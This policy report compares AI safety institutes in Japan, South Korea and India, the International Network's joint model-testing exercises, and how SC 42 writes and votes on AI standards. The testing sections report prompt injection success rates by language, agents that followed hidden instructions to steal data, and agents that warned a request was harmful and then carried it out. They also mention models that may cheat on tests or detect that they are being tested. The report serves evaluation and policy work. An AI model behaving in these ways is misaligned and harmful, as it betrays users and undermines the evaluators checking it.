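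People often argue against an AI law on the grounds that a weak state could not enforce it. Ravindran's committee acknowledged limits on India's regulatory capacity and found that officials often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate the AI they buy. A government committee on AI and copyright had promised its second paper by February 2026 but had still not prepared it in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). South Africa's department failed to check its own bibliography, which suggests it was not ready to set up five new institutions.

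Relying on existing law also requires capacity, perhaps more of it. Every regulator, from the central bank to the medical authorities, has to find people who understand AI and supervise thousands of organisations that use it. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a small team could require them to submit the safety reports they already write for California, and to report serious incidents to New Delhi or Pretoria at the same time as they notify American officials. The team would need technical experts to judge the reports and some way to make the developers comply, but it would cost much less than the institutions South Africa proposed.

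## What the safety institutes can do

The AI safety institutes of Japan, South Korea and India can test models that anyone can buy or download, and they can write testing methods for others to use. They need the developer's agreement to do anything more, because they cannot make a developer hand over a model, postpone a release or fix a fault.

Japan's government measures its institute against Britain's AI Security Institute. The Cabinet Office's April slides on strengthening the Japanese institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), put the British institute's staff at more than 200 and its initial funding at £100 million. But the British institute has no power to compel developers either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but note that it relies on frontier developers'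 goodwill for access. More staff and money would improve the Asian institutes' testing but would not give them the right to demand access to models.

| | Japan | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Cabinet strategy | AI Basic Act | Government programme |
| Host | IPA, a government IT agency | ETRI, a public research institute | IndiaAI Mission, with universities as partners |
| Staff | About 30 (March 2026) | About 30 planned at launch | Mostly researchers at partner institutions |
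| Budget | ¥8.8 billion ($55 million) in extra funds for fiscal 2025 | Unclear | About ₹205 million ($2.4 million) over five years for the mission's safety work |
| Access to unreleased models | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees |
| Power over developers | None | None, though the science ministry has some | None |
| Published evaluations | Cyber tests, including GLM-5.2 (2026) | Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 (2025) | Apparently none of a frontier model |

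### Japan: one institute, twelve ministries

Japan's institute opened in February 2024, two months after then prime minister Fumio Kishida announced it. It has no statute of its own. In June 2024, a cabinet strategy made it the country's central body for AI safety. Its secretariat is inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency.

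Twelve ministries and agencies take part in Japan's AI Safety Institute, including those for defence, health and agriculture, along with five research and technology bodies. A council led by the Cabinet Office sets government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee under the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, decides on projects, according to slides from July (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). Murakami is director part-time and is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo.

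The partners do much of the technical work. For example, the National Institute of Informatics built data sets for checking what models write in Japanese, and the electronics company NEC built a tool that detects harmful output automatically. The safety institute released both under its own name.

This arrangement gives a small institute access to people who understand hospitals, robots and power grids, but it also makes the institute slow. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute calls itself a "virtual organization" whose members work under different rules for handling information. A developer considering lending it an unreleased model would want to know exactly who could see the model and the results. The Cabinet Office plans to use security clearances, which should help.

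In April, the Cabinet Office concluded that the institute had been unable to build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, and had produced only guides for companies. It also had not looked for backdoors (hidden ways to make a model misbehave) or for models designed to manipulate people's opinions. The office blamed a lack of staff and money.

### The guide and the testing environment

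The institute's main guide covers ten aspects of an AI system:

- control of toxic output
- misinformation and manipulation
- fairness and inclusion
- high-risk or unintended use
- privacy
- security
- whether anyone can explain the output
- robustness against unexpected input
- data quality
- whether others can verify how the system works

Suppose a firm in Osaka is building a chatbot for pharmacies on top of an American model. Under the guide, the firm should check whether the chatbot leaks customers' data, gives false information about drugs or helps users poison someone. A second guide explains how to test the chatbot by attacking it, and includes a worked example with the reports that testers should write.

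In September 2025 the institute released the AI Safety Evaluation Environment, free software to make these checks easier. It comes with test questions and source code that the Osaka firm can adapt. About ten companies, including Fujitsu, NTT and Microsoft, then tried it. They found too few ready-made questions for particular industries and no clear pass mark, according to the *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026). They also wanted better tests for attacks that unfold over several messages, and several AI judges instead of one, because a single judge has its own biases.

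The lack of a pass mark matters most, because a manager who learns that the chatbot answered 3 percent of the questions badly still doesn't know whether to launch it. The institute is developing Japanese benchmarks through a separate project, JAI-Trust, with groups working on eight subjects, including bias, leaks and AI agents. This work should help companies that build products on models, but it puts little pressure on the American developer, which can ignore a Japanese guide and has far more experience with testing.

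A developer can also train its model on a fixed set of questions, which makes the test less useful. NICT, a national communications laboratory and one of the institute's partners, is working on software that keeps writing new ones. Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes two prototypes. The first generates risky requests, sends them to a model and judges the replies. In response to a request for a deceptive email from an invented authority, an openly available model wrote a message that could have drawn people into investment fraud. The second compares a model's output with a large collection of web pages. It detected errors in a foreign model's account of the plot of Momotaro, a famous Japanese folk tale.

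The communications ministry has requested about ¥46 billion ($290 million) for this work in fiscal 2027, more than five times the extra money for the institute itself. Sakura Internet, a Japanese cloud company, hopes to start running the software that year and may use it on the Japanese and foreign models it hosts. This would be a useful way around the problem of consent, because a hosting company can test models on its own servers and stop offering any that do badly. It would not work for models that developers run only on their own services.

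### From 30 staff towards 200

In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for about 200 staff at the institute, roughly as many as Britain's has. Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap, the institute would grow to 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, with no date for reaching 200.

The institute's funding has grown faster than its staff. The government gave it ¥380 million in a supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 and a year later set aside ¥8.8 billion to strengthen it, although some of this pays for research elsewhere, such as work on robot safety. The ¥8.8 billion is also meant for computers on which the institute can test frontier models and AI agents.

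To staff the institute quickly, the Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend 13 people for one or two years each. Only three of the posts were for security. Five were for guidelines, data quality and certification in areas such as health care and finance, and three were for administration. Many of the recruits will leave at about the time they have learned the job. The governing party's proposal to let the institute pay specialists more than ordinary civil servants would probably do more good, since the institute says that limits on public pay make recruitment difficult.

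The second Basic Plan in July gave these plans a clearer purpose, to evaluate how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan’s Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) expands the institute's technical work to include safeguards, tracing AI output and sharing information in a crisis. It also promises a way to use test results to change policy. The institute already expected to provide technical support for investigations under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, so its findings could lead to government advice, which a developer could still decline.

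### One evaluation, from download to publication

By October 2026 the institute had published its own cyber evaluation, only months after the Cabinet Office had said it could not evaluate models. The evaluation measured how well models could develop attack code, which exploits flaws in software. The institute tested models with open weights, meaning anyone can download the numbers the models learned in training. One was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

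GLM-5.2 scored an average of 2.80 out of 16, compared with 5.22 for Anthropic's closed-weight model Claude Opus 4.8. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that the institute judged the open models' ability to develop attack code to be "limited".

The scores work out to about 18% and 33%, which only partly supports the word "limited". A model that completes one attack can have the same average score as one that gets partway through many, but the first is a greater threat to a hospital. Even a model that gets partway could save a skilled criminal a lot of time.

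Britain's AI Security Institute also tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks. It found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This sounds more alarming than the Japanese result but is consistent with it, because an open model can be a few months behind the best closed model and score only half as much if closed models improve quickly enough. The British measure is more useful to the hospital because it shows roughly how soon criminals will be able to download a model as capable as today's best closed ones.

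The Japanese institute did not need Z.ai's permission for any of this. The position would be different for other kinds of model:

| Stage | Open-weight model | Closed model on sale | Unreleased closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the model | Download it | Buy access, which the developer can cut off | Ask the developer |
| Testing it without safeguards | Try to remove them | Ask the developer to switch them off | Ask the developer to switch them off |
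| Repeating the test a year later | Use the saved copy | Hope the developer still offers the same version | Ask again |
| Publishing the results | No permission needed | Check the terms of service | Follow whatever the two sides agreed |

Safeguards make the results of cyber tests especially hard to interpret. A closed model may fail a task because it cannot write the attack or because its developer trained it to refuse. If the institute used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, the score of 5.22 might understate what the model could do for someone who bypassed the refusals. Only Anthropic could provide a version without these safeguards.

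The institute can therefore work most independently on open models, which are usually released after the best closed ones. It can warn Japanese companies about what attackers can download. But if it finds that an open model is dangerous, it can do little to protect them, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

### What the memoranda with developers provide

The Japanese institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025 and one with OpenAI in May 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, the Anthropic memorandum covers sharing information and good practice on evaluation, developing tools and benchmarks, and exchanging views on where AI is going. The summary does not mention access to models before release.

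The April slides include plans to check new products from companies that have signed memoranda for possible misuse, and the governing party wants developers around the world to commission evaluations from the institute before they launch a frontier model. Japan also intends to ask American AI companies for early access to data on software vulnerabilities, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data from US AI firms*. These are all requests, so a developer could agree to them this year and change its mind the next.

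A developer has reason to agree, because an outside team may find faults that its own staff missed, and a government is more likely to buy a model it has tested. The Japanese institute also has people who know how a model might insult, mislead or endanger somebody in Japanese, which British testers cannot easily match. But this expertise is more useful for ordinary harms than for hacking or biological weapons, where a developer gains less from having a second, smaller institute repeat the British one's work.

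Japan is preparing a bill that could strengthen its safety institute's position, because the institute could help officials decide what information to demand from developers. But a right to see a developer's test results is weaker than a right to test the model, since the developer would still choose which tests to run.

### South Korea: a statutory role inside ETRI

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 as part of ETRI, a large public research institute for electronics and telecommunications. ETRI has engineers and equipment that a new agency would have needed years to assemble. But ETRI also develops AI, so the institute may one day have to judge its parent organisation's work.

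South Korea's AI Basic Act gave its safety institute a firmer legal basis than Japan's has. Article 12 allows the science minister to run an institute that analyses risks, researches evaluation methods and standards, and supports the safety duties for the largest models. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* describes the institute's job as overseeing safety and trust assessments, which overstates its powers, because only the ministry can inspect a developer or order it to make changes.

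The institute could still make those powers more effective. Suppose a developer reported that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks. A ministry official would probably have to take this on trust, but the institute could spend a few weeks trying to get the public version of the model to help with one, then tell the ministry whether it kept refusing. Unless the developer cooperated, the institute would have to wait until the model was on sale. Because Article 32 may not apply to any model yet, the institute may have had no such reports to check.

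The institute's best-known national evaluation tested Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao. The institute carried out the test with TTA, a Korean body for standards and testing, and the science ministry announced the results in December 2025. The model proved safer than Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, two foreign models of similar size. Those foreign models were small and more than a year old, so the ministry could learn very little about frontier developers from the comparison.

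The Korean and Japanese institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants. The Korean institute presented its work on red-teaming models with images and sound as well as text, whereas the worked example in Japan's guide uses only text. The two institutes also discussed how to evaluate models in different languages and cultures. Sharing this work would make sense, since American developers know Korean and Japanese less well than English. However, the institutes announced no agreement or joint project.

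### India: a hub with university spokes

India's IT ministry announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. The institute has a hub-and-spoke design. A small hub within the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, chooses subjects and invites proposals, and universities and other partners carry out the projects.

The mission has funded two rounds of projects on safe and trusted AI. The first round had eight projects, on subjects such as reducing bias and making a model forget part of its training data. The second had five, including software from IIT Kharagpur to detect cloned voices during a call, a study of gender bias in language models for agriculture, and a tool for testing the security of language models. These projects suit a country that wants to deal with present harms first. A laboratory in San Francisco is unlikely to test whether a model gives worse advice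 to farmers who are women.

But projects like these produce tools and papers over a year or two, while developers release models every few months. Britain's institute has permanent staff to test unreleased models. If an American company offered India two weeks with one, the hub would first have to find a university team that was free, had the right skills and could keep the work confidential.

Ravindran's committee wanted the institute to do more. The government's February summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* says the institute should have enough resources to conduct research, draft standards, develop benchmarks and advise regulators. Yet the same summary lists it among the bodies for the government to establish, a year after the minister announced it. Computing power need not be the obstacle, because the IndiaAI Mission already offers subsidised access to more than 38,000 AI chips.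 A permanent team of perhaps twenty testers would be a bigger change than a third round of projects.

### Brazil and South Africa

Brazil has no safety institute. Its data protection authority, ANPD, can give a foreign developer orders about personal data but has few people who could test a model, which puts it in almost the opposite position to Japan's institute. If Congress passed Bill 2338, ANPD would coordinate enforcement of safety rules without an institute to check whether a developer's documents were accurate.

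South Africa's withdrawn draft policy would have created an institute. The country's universities study AI, but no public body is responsible for testing general-purpose models. Kenya is the only African member of the International Network.

The Japanese testing environment is free, and a few engineers in Brasília or Pretoria could run it on any model they can download or buy access to. They would have to write new questions in Portuguese or isiZulu, but the results would give them evidence that the developer may not have collected about how the model treats Brazilians or South Africans.

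## Testing models together through the International Network

Japan and South Korea can test models more thoroughly, and in more languages, if institutes in other countries share the work. Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members have published three joint testing exercises and a guide to good practice. The exercises found weaknesses in how models behave in Japanese and Korean, and in the automated tools that testers use to grade the models, but developers are free to ignore these results.

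### Ten members and a new name

The United States started the Network in November 2024, with a first meeting in San Francisco. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. AISI listed the same ten in July 2026, so Brazil, India, South Africa and China are still not members.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped their original name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The members' work changed less than the removal of "safety" from the name suggests, because they had concentrated on testing methods from the start.

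The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also has instructions to help industry develop voluntary standards. Japanese or Korean officials could therefore expect American resistance if they wanted the Network to recommend compulsory tests. But if the US left, the Network would lose its link to the government with the most influence over frontier developers.

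### Two models in ten languages

The members began in November 2024 with a small pilot, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls a proof of concept. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on three existing benchmarks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American part covered 14 languages and that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

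In February 2025 the members presented a larger exercise on whether safeguards work outside English. Singapore and Japan led the languages part, and the UK led a separate part on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the languages part in full. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

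The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, copyright, violent crime, other crimes and prompt injection, in which someone tries to override a model's instructions. In one example, a bank's chatbot is instructed to discuss only the logged-in customer's account, and that customer asks for somebody else's balance. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran them on both models and used a third model as an automated judge to classify each answer as acceptable or not. People who knew the relevant language then graded the same answers.

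Japan's institute translated a Japanese set of sensitive questions for the other participants and put the remaining prompts into Japanese. It also ran the Japanese tests separately to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results, and graded the Japanese answers by hand.

Human graders found one model's answers acceptable 85 percent of the time on average across the languages, and the other's 74 percent. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. Prompt injection was a much bigger problem. Attacks on one model succeeded 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English, while attacks on the other succeeded 33 percent of the time in Japanese and 23 percent in English. The Korean institute found 127 cases in which an attack worked in either Korean or English, but not both, because the model had answered differently. In 98 of them, the attack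 worked in Korean.

These success rates may overstate the danger to a real product, because the testers put the chatbot's instructions and the attack in a single message, while a company would normally keep them apart. But they did this in every language, so the gap between English and the other languages is still worrying. Both models are also far behind today's best, so the lessons about grading are now more useful than the scores.

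### When the judge and the reviewers disagree

In one prompt, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a given address and wanted to use it for a DNA test. The model explained what such a test requires and recommended legal advice. The automated judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning. A human reviewer rejected it because it seemed to encourage the test. The most common disagreements were over answers like this one, where a model warned the user and then helped anyway.

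The judge and the reviewers disagreed on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers, the highest rate of any language. The rate was 15.0 percent for Telugu, 10.6 percent for Mandarin and 6.7 percent for Korean. Four of the ten languages had rates of 5 percent or less.

The Japanese institute published enough detail to work out some of these rates. It graded 400 Japanese answers from one model on privacy, copyright and the two kinds of crime. The reviewers rejected 81 answers. The judge accepted 40 of those, and it never rejected an answer that the reviewers had accepted. The two therefore disagreed on 10 percent of all the answers, but the judge missed 49 percent of the bad ones.

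The reviewers rejected only 30 of the other model's 400 answers, and the judge missed 19 of those 30, or 63 percent. The disagreement rate was about 5 percent (19 out of 400), which makes the judge look twice as reliable as it did on the first 400 answers. But the rate fell because there were fewer bad answers to miss. A regulator should therefore ask what share of the bad answers a judge catches, especially when bad answers are rare.

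Japan's overall rate of 18.9 percent is higher than either of these because it includes prompt injection, which caused more disagreements than any other category. The true rate could be higher still because, as the Japanese institute notes, the reviewers could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which may have influenced them.

The four human reviewers at South Korea's institute also often disagreed with each other, and one of them sometimes changed a grade on a second review. The institute suggested grading responses on several levels instead of as acceptable or unacceptable. Canada's institute found that whether a response was acceptable sometimes depended on local law. For example, one copyright prompt was about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada, so a model that helped someone copy it there would be doing nothing wrong.

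### Testing agents

In July 2025 the members published an exercise on AI agents, which are harder to grade because they take a series of actions. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of both. The table compares the fraud and leaks part with the earlier exercise on languages.

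| | Languages (February 2025) | Agents: fraud and leaks (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | One closed and one open model, unnamed |
| Languages | Ten | Nine, including Hindi |
| Size | Up to 699 prompts in each language | 156 tasks in each language |
| Graders | One automated judge, plus people | Two automated judges, plus people |
| Average score | 85% and 74% acceptable | 46% and 23% passed |
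| Disagreement with people | Up to 18.9% | 15% to 36% for one judge, 23% to 41% for the other |

The agents had simulated tools for jobs such as reading files and sending money. In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal the user's data. In a third kind of task, the request was innocent but easy to handle unsafely, for example because two people in the address book had the same name.

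An agent passed if it refused the harmful requests and completed the innocent ones safely, or asked for clarification when needed. It could therefore fail by acting unsafely or by being unable to do the task. About 30 percent of the innocent tasks in English failed for technical reasons, so the low scores do not mean that the agents usually did something harmful.

Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. One agent was harder to attack with hidden instructions in Farsi than in English, apparently because it was bad at following the Farsi ones. The Canadian institute, which graded the Farsi results, expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

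The closed model passed about 60 percent of tasks in English but only 40 percent in Korean. When the Korean institute compared its grades for the same tasks in the two languages, it found 50 cases where the agent passed in English and failed in Korean, and nine where the reverse happened. In Korean, the agents tended to go ahead with tasks that they would have asked the user to confirm in English. Sometimes they warned that a request was harmful and then carried it out.

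The Japanese results were closer to the English ones. The closed model did slightly worse in Japanese when the user or a hidden instruction was malicious, and slightly better on innocent tasks. The automated judge was a bigger problem than the language difference. In tasks where a hidden instruction tried to steal data, the reviewers passed one agent 76 percent of the time, while the judge passed it only 28 percent of the time. But when users openly asked for something harmful, the judge was more lenient than the reviewers. Because it erred in both directions, testers could not correct its scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

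South Korea's institute also ran its own tests. It found no significant difference in safety when it changed the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Larger models were usually safer than smaller ones, with one exception on fraud that the institute could not fully explain.

For the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on two sets of hacking puzzles. Doubling the text an agent could process and produce on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, barely increased the number of puzzles it solved. Faults in the test environment were a more serious problem. The agents ran into them on 13 to 40 percent of the puzzles they failed, so the scores may have understated what the models could do.

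Neither of these larger exercises put much pressure on developers. Vij and colleagues name the two models in the languages exercise but do not say which results belong to which model. Seah and colleagues do not name the models at all. Anonymity makes it easier for institutes to discuss their mistakes, but a bank in Seoul can't use the results to choose a safer model. By October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no later exercise from the Network.

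### Who designs the tests and who runs them

A country can take part in a joint exercise without learning how to run one. In their November 2026 study, Adan and colleagues coded whether each institute led the work, designed new tests, or ran the models itself in each exercise. They had 29 records, because ten members took part in each of the first two exercises and nine in the third, on agents, which the US did not join.

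The leaders also ran the main tests in every exercise. Singapore and the UK led all or part of all three. Japan and South Korea had more modest roles, and these changed in opposite directions:

| | Languages and cybersecurity (February 2025) | Agents (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Led the languages part with Singapore; ran its own tests | Translated tasks and graded answers; no recorded model runs |
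| South Korea | Translated prompts and graded answers; no recorded model runs | Ran its own tests with different models and settings |
| Kenya | Graded answers in Kiswahili; no recorded model runs | Wrote ten fraud tasks and graded answers; no recorded model runs |

Kenya's fraud tasks covered phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran them on its own platform, and the leaders of the testing supplied the two automated judges and the scoring rules. The judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili, but they did not control the judges. No Indian institute took part, so Singapore's institute graded the Hindi answers.

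Adan and colleagues argue that an institute must control the tests, the computers and access to the models to evaluate AI independently. They recommend that each participant lead at least one part of an exercise and get direct access to the models. This would make exercises slower and more expensive, but it is good advice if the aim is to build up more institutes.

The study's evidence is thin in places because Adan and colleagues relied on published reports, which may cover the leaders more fully than other participants. The pilot report names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records are effectively blank. The researchers also cannot tell whether an institute was unable to run models or chose not to. Canada is rich and also has no recorded model runs, so a lack of money cannot fully explain why some institutes have none.

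At least for the languages exercise, countries outside the Network can reuse its work without permission. The prompts are public, as is Moonshot, the testing software Singapore used, and anyone can download the two models. But these countries have no vote on what the Network tests next.

### The July 2026 guide

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished their first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guide is for independent evaluators who use existing tests and grade the answers automatically.

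Suppose a firm in Seoul wants to know how well a new model finds flaws in software. Under the guide, the firm should first write down exactly what it wants to measure and why. It should then choose a test that is neither too easy nor too hard, and consider whether the model might have seen the answers in training.

The firm should divide the test questions into three groups. If it had 100 questions, it might use 4 to explore how the model behaves, 72 to find the prompts and settings with which it performs best, and 24 for the final score. It should not look at the last group until it has finished adjusting the prompts and settings. Otherwise it might choose prompts that happen to suit those questions, and the score would be too high.

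The firm should try a small run before paying for a full one, and ask each question several times. Given what the joint exercises found, it should compare the automated judge's grades with human grades on a sample of answers. It should also check the model's working for signs that it cheated, for example by finding the answers online, or detected that it was being tested. The final report should give the margin of error and state whether the model's safeguards were on.

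The guide doesn't cover attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of whether a model makes people more capable of causing harm, or how to build new tests. These exclusions include the subjects of the Network's own larger exercises. Many of the guide's practices would also suit tests of agents, which the members plan to turn to next. The guide also doesn't explain how to interpret results. The firm in Seoul would learn how to produce a reliable score, but not whether that score meant the model was too dangerous to sell.

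American work strongly influenced the guide. The members cite a US draft, NIST AI 800-2, about ten times and take their three principles for designing a test from it: make results comparable, reflect real use, and control costs. NIST had already said in February that the members' early consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. The guide also draws on British advice about getting the best performance from a model and on a Singaporean handbook for testing applications.

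Japanese and Korean influence is harder to find. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published before the guide, lists eight points the members agreed on, including that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. Japan's work in the Network was mainly on this subject, but the guide has no steps for testing a model in several languages. Singapore, Canada and France wrote the three papers that accompanied the guide.

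### Japan and South Korea compare notes

At the two institutes' workshop in October 2026, Japan presented its trials in health care and robotics, as well as its work on data and on checking whether products meet requirements. South Korea presented its policy research and model evaluations. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the Japanese institute's main foreign partners until then had been its British and American counterparts and American developers.

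The organisers wanted a basis for regular exchanges. An obvious first joint project would be to repeat the prompt injection tests on current models in both languages. Each institute already has the translated prompts and reviewers who have graded such answers. If the institutes also named the models, customers in both countries could use the results.

### From a shared method to a duty

A method that institutes agree on does not bind a developer until a government or a customer requires it. South Korea could do this fairly directly through Article 32 of its AI Basic Act, which sets the safety duties for the largest models. The process might look like this:

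1. The institutes find that models are easier to attack in Korean and that automated judges miss many of the failures.
2. They agree on a better test, with Korean-speaking reviewers checking a sample of the judge's grades.
3. The science ministry makes that test part of its binding rules on Article 32.
4. A developer covered by the article runs the test and files the results.

South Korea has only partly reached the second step, and the ministry does not appear to have proposed the third. The fourth would have no effect until the government accepted that Article 32 applied to a model.

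Japan's planned bill offers another route, because officials could use the guide's methods when asking a developer what its model can do. The guide would help them less in checking whether the developer's safeguards work.

The EU has the clearest connection between testing methods and enforcement of any member, because its AI Office both takes part in the exercises and supervises developers. According to a footnote in the guide, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Independent auditors could also use the guide when they begin checking large developers under Illinois law in 2028. Standards bodies could turn parts of the guide into formal standards that laws and contracts refer to.

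A reasonable argument against making the methods compulsory too soon is that they may become outdated. In the 2025 cybersecurity tests, giving agents more than 2.5 million tokens made almost no difference, but the 2026 guide links to later British research in which larger budgets increased success rates. A law that had fixed the limit at 2.5 million would have led testers to underestimate newer models. A better rule would require developers to show that more time or computing power would not have changed the result.

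Governments would also have to decide what counts as a bad result. The guide mostly tells evaluators to consider, justify and record their choices, so a developer could follow it carefully, report that attackers succeeded a third of the time in Korean, and release the model anyway. The Network's members have not agreed on a failure rate that should prevent a release.

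## Writing technical standards

A technical standard is a published agreement on how to define, measure or do something, such as the size of A4 paper. ISO and IEC, two organisations whose members are national standards bodies, run the main international committee for AI standards, SC 42. Each participating country has one vote, so India's counts as much as America's. The committee has published a standard on how a company should manage its AI work and is still developing one for testing generative models.

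### How a standard becomes a duty

Suppose an international standard told developers to test a model's safeguards in every language in which they sell it. A developer in San Francisco could come under pressure to follow it in several ways:

- **A law refers to the standard.** South Korea's science ministry could do this in the binding notice it is drafting on Article 32.
- **A government buys only from companies that follow it.** Japan could make it a condition for supplying models to GENAI, its service for government employees.
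- **A customer puts it in a contract.** A large bank in Mumbai could demand proof of compliance and sue if the developer broke its promise. A small app company usually has to accept the developer's own terms.
- **The EU cites it.** A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that, once officially cited, gives those who follow it a presumption of complying with EU law. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to defend its own method.

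World Trade Organization (WTO) rules push governments to use international standards. Under the agreement on technical barriers to trade, a country that regulates a product must base its rules on the relevant international standard, if there is one, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. If the country follows the standard for a legitimate purpose such as safety, its rules are presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Brazil could therefore defend a test for AI in imported X-ray machines more easily if the test came from SC 42 than if Brazilian officials had invented it.

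The WTO has six principles for deciding whether a standard is international, including openness and consensus. ISO and IEC wrote the Directives, the rules for their committees, to protect these principles (ISO/IEC, 2026). But the trade agreement covers goods, and an online chatbot is probably a service, for which the WTO's rules on standards are looser. Governments are therefore under less pressure to use international standards for the models that worry them most than for goods such as X-ray machines.

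### From proposal to publication

SC 42 first met in 2018. It belongs to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. By September 2025 it had 49 participating members, 26 observers and more than 800 experts, and had published 40 documents, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). The American standards body, ANSI, provides its secretariat, and ISO lists an American, Wael Diab, as chair until the end of 2027.

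A new edition of the Directives took effect on 5 October 2026. Under these rules, a full international standard goes through the following stages:

1. **Proposal.** A national body, for example, suggests a standard, and the committee's members vote on whether to start work.
2. **Drafting.** Experts in a working group write the text.
3. **Committee draft.** Members have 8 to 16 weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair judges whether there is consensus. A country that keeps objecting has a right to a hearing but not a veto.
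4. **Enquiry draft.** National bodies have 12 weeks to vote.
5. **Final draft.** If the committee makes technical changes after that vote, national bodies usually vote again, over six weeks. If it makes none, it can skip this stage.
6. **Publication.** ISO and IEC publish the standard within six weeks of its approval.

The comment period and the two votes take at least 26 weeks in total, and the drafting takes much longer. SC 42 approved the project plan for its management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in October 2020 and published the standard in December 2023, by which time ChatGPT had come out. Even a change to the committee's terminology standard had a 36-month timetable, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has on file.

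### How many votes block a draft?

An enquiry draft or final draft passes if it meets both of these conditions:

- At least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour.
- No more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Abstentions do not count. Nor do votes against a draft if the country gives no technical reasons.

Suppose 30 participating members cast votes that count, and nobody else votes. If eight vote against a draft, it fails. The 22 votes in favour (73 percent) exceed the two-thirds required, but the eight against (26.7 percent) exceed the one-quarter allowed. With seven against (23.3 percent), the draft passes. Japan, South Korea, Brazil, India and South Africa could therefore block a draft with three allies.

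They would need many more allies to get a draft approved against determined opposition:

| Votes that count | Votes against needed to block | Allies the five need to block | Votes in favour needed to pass | Allies the five need to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 3 | 23 | 18 |
| 40 | 11 | 6 | 30 | 25 |
| 49 | 13 | 8 | 37 | 32 |

Abstentions make a draft easier to block. If six of the 30 countries abstained, only 24 votes would count, seven votes against would block the draft, and the five countries would need two allies.

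If a draft is blocked, the committee can revise it and hold another vote, turn it into a less authoritative document called a Technical Specification, or cancel the project. The threat of a block is therefore most useful for bargaining. For example, the five countries could threaten to vote against a testing standard unless it covered languages other than English. But they would have to agree on this demand first, and they do not appear to vote as a group.

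### Who represents the five countries

All five countries were participating members of the parent committee, JTC 1, at its November 2025 meeting, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025). Japan, South Korea and India have also been participating members of SC 42 for years. Brazil and South Africa were not when SC 42 had 39 participating members, but ten more countries have gained that status since, and either could be among the ten. Observers can also help block a draft, because their votes count towards the one-quarter limit.

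The table shows their roles as of September 2025, with some earlier ones from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

| Country | National body | Roles in SC 42's work |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japanese Industrial Standards Committee (JISC) | Leads the working group on uses of AI and a joint group on health |
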